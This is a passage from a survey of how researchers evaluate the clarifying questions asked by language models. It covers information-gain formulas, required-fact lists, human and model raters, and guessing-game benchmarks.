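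### Good questions that are not on the list

A list of required facts contains only what its writers thought of. A doctor may ask about a medicine that the diagnostic procedure leaves out, or a programmer may ask about an error that the client never considered. Marking such questions wrong penalizes the asker for thinking of something the list's writers missed. The precision score that Fang and colleagues used for CONTRA has this problem, because it counts any question that matches nothing on their list as a mistake.

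The objection hardly applies to QuestBench. Its rules define the whole problem, so a program can check every available question, and the scorer accepts any sufficient variable.

In the logic tasks in MT-InfoSeek, 96.8% of the problems have more than one minimal sufficient set, so Huang and colleagues choose one set for each problem and tell the asker which other facts it may not ask for. This choice doesn't affect how they judge whether the asker has enough information at the end, but it determines what the asker can ask. To check whether this affected the results, they chose different sets for the problems with k = 3 and retested four models. The share of dialogues with enough information changed by −0.5 to 7.2 percentage points, and none of these changes clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

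The clinical tasks are more vulnerable. The asker sees a list of permitted topics, and a language model matches each question to the findings on record. The model replies "Not sure" if nothing matches, even if a real patient could have answered. Huang and colleagues checked 200 of its replies and found clear errors in 7% and debatable matches in another 5%. The most common error was accepting a question that was only related to one on the list, such as a question about the type of hair loss instead of how long it had lasted. Such errors give the asker information it didn't ask for.

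ClarEval gives credit only for the goals and requirements that its annotators listed. A question they didn't anticipate earns no credit, and if it uses up a turn, the agent also gets less credit for the requirements it recovers afterwards.

SWE-Clar answers the objection best, because its judge assesses what the agent understood rather than the questions it asked. The simulated client can answer questions that nobody planned for, and asking them loses the agent no points. A question improves the agent's score if the reply helps it work out one of the 512 requirements, but a question that uncovers something outside those requirements still earns nothing.

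This solution loses much of the advantage of using known facts. It can show that an agent found out what the client wanted, but it no longer marks individual questions as right or wrong, and it needs a model to judge the agent's answers.

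## Judging a question by ratings from people and models

A list of required facts shows what an asker found out, but not how it asked. Suppose the assistant booking the flight to London needs to check the name on the user's passport. It could ask "Does your passport show your former surname?" or "Any name discrepancy, document versus profile?" A user who understands both questions would give the same answer to each. The questions then have the same expected information gain (EIG), the same value for the booking and the same place on a list of required facts, but almost any user would prefer the first.

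People who rate questions can take such differences into account. They notice when a question is off the subject, confusing or rude, or when the user has no way of knowing the answer. The formulas don't measure tact, but they cover some of the other problems indirectly. For example, a confusing question gets more wrong answers, which lowers its EIG, but someone first has to judge from its wording how often users would misunderstand it.

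Researchers can also collect ratings for almost any conversation, because a rater doesn't need the list of hypotheses, value for each outcome or record of missing facts that other measures rely on.

### A formula that rewards "What else?"

*Stay Hungry, Stay Focused* (Qi, Zhang and Manning, 2020) provides the best evidence that raters notice something the formulas don't capture. Qi, Zhang and Manning trained a small language model to play a student who questions a teacher. The student knows only the topic of the conversation, such as one period in a singer's career, while the teacher has a passage about it.

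Qi and colleagues measured how informative a question was by how many new words its answer contained. The score is 1 minus the largest share of the answer's words that also occur in any single earlier answer. If an answer has ten words and four of them occur in the earlier answer that overlaps with it most, the question scores 0.6. "What else?" nearly always scores high on this measure, because the reply is nearly always new. The researchers therefore added a second score for how specific a question was to the conversation, and trained the model on both.

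The trained model's questions averaged 0.75 for informativeness, compared with 0.64 for the questions people had asked at the same points, and scored very slightly higher on specificity. Part of the lead on informativeness arose because a question that the passage doesn't answer scores zero, and the people asking couldn't see the passage.

Two doctoral students compared a person's question with the model's at 200 points, without knowing which was which. They judged the model's question at least as informative as the person's 80% of the time, but overall they preferred the person's question in 56% of comparisons and the model's in 18%. Qi and colleagues attributed this mainly to model questions that were too generic, and to some that lacked common sense, such as "What did he do after his death?"

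### Scales, rankings and forced choices

The students in that experiment ranked the questions and could declare ties. Other researchers use scales. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Information Gaps with Comprehensive Answers*, studied follow-up questions to explanations people had posted on Reddit. For each one, three raters first decided whether it was a valid question. If it was, they noted errors such as repetition, then rated how much reasoning the question took, how relevant it was and how much new information it would bring. The scale for new information ran from 0 (none) through 1 (little) and 2 (some) to 3 (a lot).

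A scale gives every question its own score, but one rater may choose "some" where another would choose "a lot" for the same question. Rankings and forced choices, in which the rater must pick one of two questions, avoid this problem because only the order counts. But a poor question can still beat a worse one, so a high win rate doesn't show that the questions are good.

Agreement between raters also depends on the criterion. The two students agreed on 80% of their comparisons for informativeness, but on only 71% for overall quality and 69% for specificity. The lower agreement on overall quality complicates the case for human judgement, because raters can use that criterion to consider everything the formulas leave out.

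Raw agreement can also look better than it is, because two people will sometimes agree by chance. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of cases on which the raters agreed and C is the share expected by chance. The builders of *ClarifyMT-Bench*, a set of 6,120 conversations that begin with unclear requests, had two people decide independently which of a sample of items to keep. They agreed on 86% of them. Their kappa was only 0.60, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 66%. That figure concerns the selection of items, not the quality of a model's questions. For their ratings of follow-up questions, Liu and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.77, which is good for such a subjective task.

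An early benchmark for search engines shows how researchers can evaluate questions without ratings. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) built Qulac for searches that could have several meanings. It contains 762 pairs of a topic and a facet, which is one thing a person might want to know about the topic, and more than 10,000 questions with their answers. The engine picks a question, receives the stored answer and searches again, so nobody has to reply during the test. The engine's score depends on how good the results are.

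A single question improved the accuracy of the top result by more than 150% when an idealised system always picked a good one. *ConvAI3* (2020) followed with ClariQ, a challenge for systems that generate clarifying questions in dialogue. Scoring by search results is inexpensive and objective, but it is one of the measures that judge a question by its consequences. A clumsy question could still score well if its stored answer helped the search.

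### Replacing the raters with a model

Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that rates other models' questions. For ClarifyMT-Bench, researchers sampled 30 requests for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. They had GPT-4.1 score the models' questions from 0 (irrelevant or unhelpful) to 5 (fully appropriate for resolving the ambiguity). Models generally scored well when something concrete was missing, such as the user's goal, and worse when they had to work out a less explicit intention.

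People also rated questions on the same scale. Their scores had a moderate correlation of 0.66 with the judge's, so one set of scores accounts for about 43% of the variation in the other. People gave more very high and very low scores than the judge did. Both gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest average and gave low scores to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge like this can probably tell a strong model from a weak one, but its score for a particular question is much less reliable.

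GPT-4.1 was also one of the ten models tested and had helped write the unclear requests, so it might have favored questions like its own. It didn't rank itself first, but a bias too small to put it first could still have affected the scores.

The judge in Zhao and colleagues' three-model framework has an advantage over most raters because it sees the full query that the simulated user had in mind. It scores most criteria from 1 to 5. These were the averages over 200 dialogues.

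| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each question is relevant to what is unclear | 4.48 |
| The questions are clear and concise | 4.25 |
| The asker tried to clarify everything necessary | 4.15 |
| The asker dealt well with requests the system doesn't support | 3.75 |

The judge's scores for the third criterion, completeness, had a correlation of 0.87 with one person's scores on 50 dialogues. This is much higher than the figure for ClarifyMT-Bench, but the person was one of the paper's authors. Completeness is also the easiest of the four criteria to check, because the judge can compare the dialogue with the full query and take off a point for each thing the asker missed. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the judge's scores with a person's for relevance or clarity, the two criteria that describe the questions themselves.

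A dialogue can also fail when its questions score well for wording. In one kind of failure, the simulated user is asked which month a forecast should cover and replies, "The upcoming summer month." The asker accepts this, although it could mean June, July or August. The question was relevant and clear, but the asker should have followed it with another to find out which month the user meant.

### Well-worded questions that miss the point

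*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) measured the difference between wording questions well and asking about the right things. Its 130 tasks have an agent operate a simulated phone for a fictional user called Jordan Avery. The agent can read a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant that is, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests. A good agent asks for those two details but doesn't ask which restaurant Jordan means.

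A model judge rated the form of each message an agent sent to the user. It checked whether the message made clear what the agent wanted to know, whether the user could plausibly answer, and whether the agent listed the options when there were only a few. Separately, the judge compared the agents' requests with a list of details only the user could supply. The researchers then computed the same two scores as in the CONTRA test: recall, the share of the listed details that the agents asked for, and precision, the share of their requests that were on the list.

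| Agent | Messages sent | Form | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 98.6% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 34 | 98.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 100% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 27 | 100% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 100% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 100% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 11 | 93.9% | 10.6% | 70.6% |

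The scores for form are so high that they hardly distinguish the agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored lowest, only because two of its messages left out the options. Recall varies by a factor of four, and even the best agent asked about less than half of what it needed. Kimi K3 has a perfect score for form but asked about less than a sixth of the missing details.

One reason for the contrast is that a judge can rate only the messages an agent sends. In one task, Jordan wanted a ride "with friends", five people in all. The agent assumed there would be four at most and booked a car that was too small. It didn't ask how many people were coming, so the judge had no question to rate poorly. An agent that usually guesses and occasionally asks an easy question can therefore get an excellent average rating.

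The agents could also ask more. When Ning and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to clear up open details before starting, its recall rose from 26% to 85% and the share of tasks it completed successfully rose from 39% to 54%. Its precision fell from 60% to 43% because it also asked more unnecessary questions. The form of a message doesn't reveal this fault either. "Which restaurant do you usually go to?" is a clear question that Jordan can easily answer, but the answer is already in the log.

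Human annotators checked the judge's work on 100 of the agents' attempts. They agreed with 95% of the judgements used to calculate recall and 94% of those used to calculate precision, but they didn't check the scores for form.

### What the rater knows

How much a rating can establish depends on what the rater can see. Someone who sees only the conversation can tell whether a question is clear, polite and on the subject, but usually can't tell whether the answer will matter. In the flight example, such a rater would probably give high marks to "Is the trip for work or for pleasure?" because it is natural and easy to answer. The question is useless, though, since the same ticket is best either way.

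Showing the rater the user's full intent, as Zhao and colleagues do, solves this problem but can create another. A rater who knows that the passport shows the former surname may rate the question about it highly, while one who knows that it shows the current name may think the same question a waste of time. The question was equally good in both cases, because the assistant had to decide whether to ask it when there was a 5% chance of a problem. Realised information gain has the same flaw, since it rewards lucky guesses. Researchers can reduce the effect on ratings by telling raters what information was missing but not what the answer turned out to be.

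Human and model raters can say whether a question seems reasonable, but they don't have to stop and answer it, so a high rating doesn't show that users will be satisfied after being asked.

### Do ratings agree with information gain?

If people's ratings closely followed EIG, researchers could use whichever was easier to obtain. Huang and colleagues tested whether they do, using a forced choice at 200 moments from games of twenty questions. For each moment, they paired the question Qwen3-30B had asked with one that GPT-5-mini wrote from the same point in the game. A person saw the list of possible targets, the earlier questions and answers, and the two new questions in random order. The person didn't know the hidden target, which model had written which question, or the EIG of either. They chose the question they thought would better narrow down the possibilities and rated their confidence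 from 1 to 3.

The person chose the question with the higher EIG in 153 of the 200 pairs, or 76.5%, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 86.5% in the roughly 74 pairs where confidence was highest, and about 71% at each lower confidence level. Many pairs had similar EIGs. Agreement was 72% when the two questions differed by less than 5% of the remaining uncertainty, and above 80% when they differed by more.

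A single annotator made all 200 choices, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Some of the 47 disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, and others may come from errors in the EIG, because the researchers relied on a language model to judge how the answerer would reply for each possible target.

The instructions also limit the result. The annotator had to choose the question that would narrow the possibilities more, which is what EIG measures. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation matches a person's judgment of which question narrows the possibilities more, and Huang and colleagues claim no more than that. A person asked to choose the better question might have chosen differently.

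Liu and colleagues found a much weaker link between an automatic measure and human ratings of follow-up questions. They had GPT-4 write a fuller answer to each original question. A follow-up counted as informative if the fuller answer covered it and the original answer did not. Suppose the original answer says that clouds form when water vapor cools, and the fuller one adds that the vapor condenses around dust. The follow-up "What role do particles play in cloud formation?" would count as informative.

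People rated the questions that passed this test 1.29 on average on the scale from 0 to 3, and the others 1.07. The difference is statistically significant but small, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings) of 0.215. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random question that passed the test would be rated higher than a random one that failed only about 56% of the time.

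This automatic measure involves no probabilities, so it differs from EIG, and the result is not direct evidence against information gain. The result does show that averages can be misleading. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of a question-writing model, and the automatic measure's averages put them in the same order as the human ratings did. Yet the measure would be little better than chance for choosing between two particular questions.

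### People as judges and as authors

In the Battleship experiments of Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, people were better at choosing informative questions from a list than at thinking of them. Wang and Lake (2019), in *Modeling Question Asking Using Neural Program Generation*, looked more closely at the questions from the 2017 study by Rothe and colleagues, about 600 in all, written for 18 partly uncovered boards. Each board hides three ships, which are two, three or four squares long.

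The questions people asked most often were reasonably good. About 31% of questions asked for the length of a particular ship. If the three lengths are equally likely, such a question has an EIG of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while "Is the blue ship horizontal?" can't exceed 1 bit. But people seem to have used many of the same questions whatever the board looked like. Wang and Lake trained one model with access to the board and one without, and the two predicted people's questions almost equally well. Access to the board clearly helped only when little uncertainty remained. By then the asker may already know the answer to a standard question and has to work out what would still be useful to ask.

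Wang and Lake also trained a model only on questions sampled to favor a high EIG. It predicted people's questions far less well than a model that was further trained on real examples. They take this as a sign that people's questions differ greatly from those that EIG favors, which they say fits what Rothe and colleagues reported in 2018. Some of the difference may be stylistic, because the sampled questions were computer-generated formulas that nobody would phrase in quite that way.

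People's choices among several candidate questions are therefore a better standard for a model than the questions people write themselves, at least when the only aim is to narrow down the possibilities. But in the conversations that Qi and colleagues studied, where raters could consider everything about a question, they usually preferred the questions written by people.

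## Does the type of a question show its quality?

Several researchers have applied the two question types from the studies of children, constraint-seeking and hypothesis-scanning (a direct guess), to language models. The experiments suggest that models that ask more constraint-seeking questions often don't search better, which limits the usefulness of counting types as a measure of quality. Counting types is easier than computing expected information gain (EIG), because the wording usually shows a question's type, while EIG requires an answer for every hypothesis.

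### GPT-3 and the monster who was late

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, two versions of the story about Toma, the monster who is often late for school. In one version, Toma was often late because of a broken bicycle, so the better question was a direct guess about the bicycle. In the other, the reasons varied, but half involved something Toma could not find, so the better question was about that whole group. GPT-3 picked the better question both times.

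This is weak evidence that the model could adapt its strategy. Two correct choices could be luck, and Binz and Schulz warn that GPT-3's training data may have included the published experiments or similar texts. GPT-3's answer to another classic problem, Wason's card task, depended on the order of the cards. It correctly chose the A and the 7 when the prompt listed the cards in the usual order, but chose the A and the K when the order changed. And the Toma test supplied the questions, so GPT-3 only had to choose a good one.

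### More constraint-seeking questions, longer games

In *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write its own questions. It played 90 games, each with a list of eight candidates, four from one category, such as birds, and four from another, such as weapons. The game ended only when the asker named the target, so a perfect asker would halve the list twice, leaving two candidates, and then need one or two guesses.

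| Asker | Constraint-seeking share | Questions per game | Constraint-seeking questions per game | Guesses per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect asker | 57% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT | 74% | 7.2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Asker that only guesses | 0% | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

ChatGPT had the highest share of constraint-seeking questions and the longest games. It asked twice as many questions as a perfect asker, and more than an asker that just reads out the list. (Bertolazzi and colleagues use an approximate formula to put the number for the list-reading asker at 4.) The last two columns are rough because they multiply the share by the length of the game, but they suggest that about nine tenths of ChatGPT's extra questions were constraint-seeking.

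The order of its questions also looked sensible, with features first and guesses towards the end. Its first question was nearly as informative as the best possible one, but its later questions made poor use of the earlier answers. In the games with eight candidates, 39% of its second questions had an EIG of zero, and in 57% of the games in the table it kept asking questions after only one candidate remained.

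In their supplement, Bertolazzi and colleagues report that 8% of ChatGPT's questions were pseudoconstraint-seeking (about a feature that only one candidate had). They counted these as guesses. If they had counted them as constraint-seeking, that share would have been 82%, and ChatGPT would have looked even better.

The exact figures are less certain, because ChatGPT also played the answerer and supplied the answers used to compute EIG. It answered 83% of a sample of 180 questions correctly. In one game it accepted "a scarf" as correct when the target was socks. Such errors could explain some of the wasted questions, but probably not a game twice the ideal length.

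### Training a model on information gain

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) tested this more directly in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*. They trained Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model, to ask questions with a higher EIG, then checked how the question types changed. They used 10,000 games with eight candidates each.

At each turn, the model proposed a question and answered it for every remaining candidate, which gave the question's expected information gain (EIG). If the question did not split the candidates evenly, the model proposed others until one did. The researchers paired each question that split the candidates evenly (an EIG of 1 bit) with rejected questions from the same turn that had an EIG below 0.8. They then used the resulting 55,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to be more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less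 likely to write the other.

Under these cut-offs, the rating of a guess depends on how many candidates are left. With eight left, a guess has an EIG of 0.54 bits, so it could serve as a bad example. With four left, it has 0.81 bits, slightly too much to count as bad. With two left, it has 1 bit and counts as ideal. The training therefore discouraged guesses only at the start of the game and encouraged them at the end.

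The table shows the results on five sets of new games, before and after training. A game counts as won if the model found the target at the first attempt, within 20 questions.

| Test set (number of candidates) | Share of guesses | EIG of guesses | EIG of constraint-seeking questions | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories (8) | 47% → 60% | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 57% → 69% |
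| Everyday things (8) | 44% → 68% | 0.22 → 0.33 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 51% → 61% |
| Celebrities (8) | 32% → 54% | 0.15 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.59 | 71% → 72% |
| Familiar categories (16) | 39% → 51% | 0.19 → 0.27 | 0.39 → 0.51 | 44% → 51% |
| Concrete and abstract concepts (29) | 64% → 62% | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 17% → 31% |

On the first four sets, a larger share of the trained model's questions were guesses, but it won more games and needed two to three fewer questions to win. Its constraint-seeking questions also gained 0.17 bits more on average. On the fifth set, the share of constraint-seeking questions rose slightly, while the average EIG of all questions fell from 0.31 to 0.28. The share of constraint-seeking questions therefore moved in the opposite direction to EIG on all five sets, so a researcher who relied on it would have misjudged whether training improved the model's questions.

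The count is misleading because it is a share, and the share of guesses rose mainly because games became shorter. Multiplying the shares by the average length of a successful game shows that, on each of the first four sets, the number of guesses per game changed by less than half a question, while the number of constraint-seeking questions fell by 1.7 to 2.8.

By the same arithmetic, the constraint-seeking questions in a successful game on the first set had a combined EIG of about 1.6 bits before training and 1.3 bits afterwards. The average EIG rose by 0.17 bits because the model asked fewer questions that provided no information, but its best questions did not necessarily improve.

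In one game, for example, the candidates were four birds and four mammals, and the target was a fox. Both versions of the model first asked whether the target was a bird, and the answer was no. The untrained model then asked whether it was a mammal, a constraint-seeking question with an EIG of zero. The trained model asked whether it was a large hoofed animal, which separated the elk and buffalo from the fox and hamster. The trained model finished in three questions, while the untrained model took four.

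This was typical of the first test set. The average EIG of questions that followed a "no" rose from 0.21 to 0.33, while the average for questions that followed a "yes" barely changed. The model still played poorly after training, since about 60% of its follow-up questions had an EIG of zero.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also trained a version of the model to imitate dialogues that contained only even splits. Its questions were more informative than the original model's, but it won 47% of games on the first set, down from 57% before training.

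### Models that guess too little

A high share of constraint-seeking questions can also mean that a model fails to commit to an answer. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, to play twenty questions without a list of candidate answers. Before this training, the models rarely guessed, so the researchers rewarded only quick wins in the first half of training to encourage guessing. They added a reward for EIG in the second half.

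After training, the smaller model guessed more often and earlier, and its success rate rose from 8% to 21% on animals and from 7% to 17% on plants. In one game, the untrained version asked 18 questions about a plant's features, such as whether its leaves were glossy or variegated, and made only two guesses. It never guessed the target, a fir. The trained version found it on the sixteenth question, after guessing pine, cedar and spruce.

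The larger model's share of guesses hardly changed with training, and its success rate rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points. This suggests that guessing caused the smaller model's improvement, but the training also changed other habits that could have contributed. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check by applying the same method to a different model without the reward for winning. That model did no better than the untrained one unless it could reason before asking. The reward for winning, from which the smaller model learned to guess, may therefore explain much of the smaller model's improvement.

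The larger untrained model also asked some constraint-seeking questions that achieved little. When the target was a honey bee, it asked about thirteen kinds of mammal, from deer to hippopotamuses, without ever asking whether the animal was a mammal. Most of these questions covered several species, such as sheep and goats, so they would count as constraint-seeking, but they worked much like guesses.

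### Sorting questions by subject

Finer categories might avoid this problem. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B try to identify 858 everyday objects by asking questions, without a list of candidates, and sorted the questions by subject. It measured information gain in two ways, by how a model's beliefs about the object changed and by how many objects in a knowledge base still fit. The table gives each type's average gain in standard deviations above or below the mean.

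| Type | Example | Share of questions | Gain from beliefs | Gain from knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | What color is it? | 38% | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Direct guess | Is it a table? | 22% | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Category | Is it an instrument? | 14% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Function | Is it used for communication? | 24% | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Location | Is it usually indoors? | 3% | −0.19 | +0.08 |

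Attribute questions gained the most on both measures. Direct guesses were above average on one measure and below average on the other, so these results don't show whether guessing is a good or bad habit. The differences between types are all small, and the questions within each type must vary a lot. Attribute and function questions are also more common early in the game and guesses more common later, so the averages partly reflect when the questions were asked.

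Another experiment gives better evidence about question types because it controlled which ones the model could use. With no restriction, the model identified 39% of the objects. When Hutson and colleagues allowed only attribute questions and direct guesses, it still identified 36%. It identified 31% with only function questions and guesses, and 18% with only location questions and guesses. Attribute questions probably do well because an object has many attributes, such as size, shape and material, while a model soon runs out of useful questions about where an object is found.

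Questions about sensible subjects aren't always useful. In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a game in which the asker must work out which of eight uses, such as conducting heat, a hidden object has. Before giving its final answer, the asker may ask only about physical properties, so it can't test the uses one by one.

The models tended to start with the object's material and move on to its shape, which seems reasonable. But the information gain from their questions fell sharply after the fifth question and approached zero, even though they kept asking about different properties. Their success rates ranged from 15% to 46%, compared with 64% for people. Jiang and colleagues also tried asking the same 20 common questions in every game, and this fixed list did about as well as most of the smaller models.

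### Using the types to find the fault

Question types are more useful for explaining a low EIG than for replacing EIG as a measure of quality. Two models can have the same low average EIG because one guesses too early and the other asks about features that earlier answers have already established. The first model needs to ask about features that several candidates share, while the second needs to keep track of the answers. EIG has to be broken down by question type and turn to tell these faults apart.

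ChatGPT's questions about features were yielding little information, so Bertolazzi and colleagues told it to list the remaining candidates before each question. The average game length fell from 7.2 to 6.4 questions, and the share of questions about candidates already ruled out fell from 13.5% to 8.4%.

Hutson and colleagues looked at sequences of question types and found a different fault. Llama often asked several nearly identical questions in a row, such as whether an object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany, and its information gain fell each time it repeated a type. When they barred it from asking two questions of the same type in a row, its success rate rose from 39% to 80%. The rule didn't favor any particular type, so the improvement came from variety, not from a larger share of "good" types.

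Comparing counts of question types across experiments is risky because the instructions can determine the result. In one of their tests, Dong and colleagues tell the asker to start broad and not to guess a specific animal early. Mazzaccara and colleagues tell their asker to guess once one or two candidates remain. A difference between the two counts could reflect how well each model follows instructions rather than how well it searches.

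No published study appears to have sorted the questions of the leading models of late 2026 into constraint-seeking and hypothesis-scanning, so it is unknown whether these models still ask as many empty constraint-seeking questions as ChatGPT did in 2023. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) used the two types, but on older models, and Jiang and colleagues sorted questions only by physical property. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4, on a game in which the target is the main idea of a research paper. To study strategy, it tracked how each model's best guess changed during the game, and found that weaker models either stayed with one direction too long or tried too many.

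## Can information gain be computed in open conversation?

The rules of a guessing game provide most of what a researcher needs to compute expected information gain (EIG). When a user asks for a laptop, the researcher has no such rules and must use other means, usually a language model, to list the possible intents, estimate how likely each one is and predict how the user would answer a candidate question.

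The list is a problem even before anyone assigns probabilities, because entropy depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. "A cheap laptop for school" and "an inexpensive laptop for studying" describe the same intent. A program that lists them separately with equal weight computes 1 bit of uncertainty where there is none, and then rewards questions that separate them. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out a similar problem with code, where many different programs do the same thing, and suggest measuring uncertainty about a program's output instead of its text.

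In Battleship, Grand and colleagues can translate a question into a program that works out the answer for any board. Open conversation has no board to run such a program on, so researchers have had to estimate information gain instead.

### Whose probabilities count

Suppose the answerer picks one of the eight animals at random, but the asker wrongly believes that the dog has a probability of 1/2 and the other seven are equally likely. The value of a question then depends on whether the formula uses the asker's probabilities or the true ones.

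| Question | Asker's beliefs | True probabilities | Asker's beliefs, true answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the dog? | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| Does it have four legs? | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The last column uses Choudhury and colleagues' definition of an ideal question. It measures how uncertain the asker would be after each answer, weighting the answers by how often they actually occur. The guess is slightly negative because the answer is usually no, and the asker is more uncertain once its favourite is ruled out.

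An asker in a real conversation can't use this definition because it doesn't know how often each answer really occurs, so it has to rely on its own forecasts. A researcher comparing several askers has a reason to use an outside scorer instead, since an asker with bad beliefs would give its own bad questions high marks. But an outside scorer may unfairly call a question redundant when the asker has missed a conclusion and still needs the answer, as may have happened with the children in the alien planet game.

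Another weakness of the ideal definition is that it measures how uncertain the asker ends up, but not whether the asker is right. An asker that jumps to a confident, false conclusion after every answer would score very well.

### A fixed pool of candidates

Huang and colleagues use an outside scorer for the twenty questions games in MT-InfoSeek. The scorer has a list of candidates, which the asker lacks. One such list contains 405 animals, places, foods and objects. After each game, a language model answers each of the asker's questions for every candidate with "yes", "no" or "pass". It passes when a question has no clear answer, such as whether a dog is large.

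Every candidate starts with the same probability. After each reply, the scorer multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if the model's answer for that candidate matches the reply, by 0.50 if the model's answer was a pass, and by 0.02 otherwise. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A mistaken answer makes the true target less likely but doesn't eliminate it. The scorer also uses these three weights, rescaled, to forecast the reply when it computes EIG.

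With the eight animals, these weights give "Does it have four legs?" an EIG of 0.84 bits instead of 1, because they allow for mistakes. If the model answers "Is it large?" with yes for the horse, cow and shark, no for the cat, and pass for the other four, the EIG is 0.62 bits. A vague question is still fairly informative, partly because a reply of "pass" is evidence that the animal is medium-sized.

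Huang and colleagues also report the "pass mass", the share of probability on candidates for which the question has no clear answer, which is 50% in this example. For most models, the pass mass rose during the game as the remaining candidates became harder to tell apart, though several of the stronger models stayed accurate anyway.

To compare turns, they divide a question's EIG by the entropy that remains at that point. This skews comparisons between early and late questions, though not between questions asked at the same point in a game. An even split scores about 0.10 when 405 equally likely candidates remain and 0.84 when two remain, although no yes-or-no question could do better in either case. A model that rules out many candidates early will tend to score higher on later questions just because less uncertainty is left.

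The pool also has to contain the target. A second set of games has 200 targets but only 188 candidates, so some targets must be missing from the pool or repeated. If the target is missing, correct replies will shift probability towards objects that resemble it, and the entropy will fall as though the asker were succeeding.

### Hypotheses from the asker's own model

Choudhury and colleagues do without a pool. Their method, BED-LLM, helps a model choose its next question, and the same model supplies everything the formula needs:

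1. The model lists varied candidates that fit the conversation so far.
2. It checks each candidate against every earlier answer. The method discards those that don't fit and gives the rest equal weight. Candidates that survive one turn stay on the list for the next.
3. The model proposes several questions with a limited choice of answers.
4. For each question and candidate, the method reads off the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer.
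5. It computes the EIG of each question and asks the one with the highest.

Step 2 includes a check because models are poor at keeping to information already given in the conversation. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but its list of 15 names included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Models can also produce the same few candidates repeatedly. When the researchers drew 200 candidates one at a time, a handful of famous names, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the sample.

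Some answers would be hard to predict even if the asker knew the target. Step 4 accounts for this by subtracting the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain once the target was known. Grand and colleagues make the same kind of subtraction for an answerer's mistakes, but here the amount varies from question to question. These illustrative figures come from a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century.

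| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | If the person were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A method that used only the first column of numbers would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. But the answer to the metal question would provide almost no information, because the asker has no data on which kind of metal any of the candidates prefers.

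Choudhury and colleagues tested the method with six language models on three sets (100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things), then changed one part of it at a time. The success rates below are averages over the 18 combinations of model and set.

| Method | Targets identified |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| Without subtracting the uncertainty that would remain | 58% |
| Model picks the question it judges most informative | 39% |
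| Model simply asks | 30% |
| Without checking candidates against earlier answers | 27% |

The check against earlier answers mattered most. Without it, the elaborate calculation did slightly worse than no calculation, although bad candidates can worsen the final guess as well as the questions.

These results show that the estimates are good enough to help a model choose between questions, but not that a question with an estimated EIG of 0.8 bits really removes 0.8 bits of uncertainty. The calculation omits any target the model doesn't generate and weights the rest equally, although players tend to pick famous people. Step 3 also excludes open-ended questions, which are common in conversation.

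BED-LLM has also worked on film recommendation, a task closer to a real request. It could ask a simulated user five questions about their taste in films, and each hypothesis was a paragraph describing a possible taste. The resulting recommendations were rated higher than when the model was simply left to ask its own questions, though the advantage was smaller than in the guessing games. The version that didn't subtract the remaining uncertainty brought no improvement. It might ask about a favourite ice cream because the answer is hard to predict, even though it reveals nothing about films.

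### When the probabilities are unreliable

BED-LLM gives its candidates equal weight partly because a model's own probabilities are often far too confident. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overconfidence can badly distort entropy estimates. When Llama-3.1-8B had to identify one of 20 animals, the entropy computed from its probabilities stayed about the same throughout the game, although it should have fallen as the answers came in.

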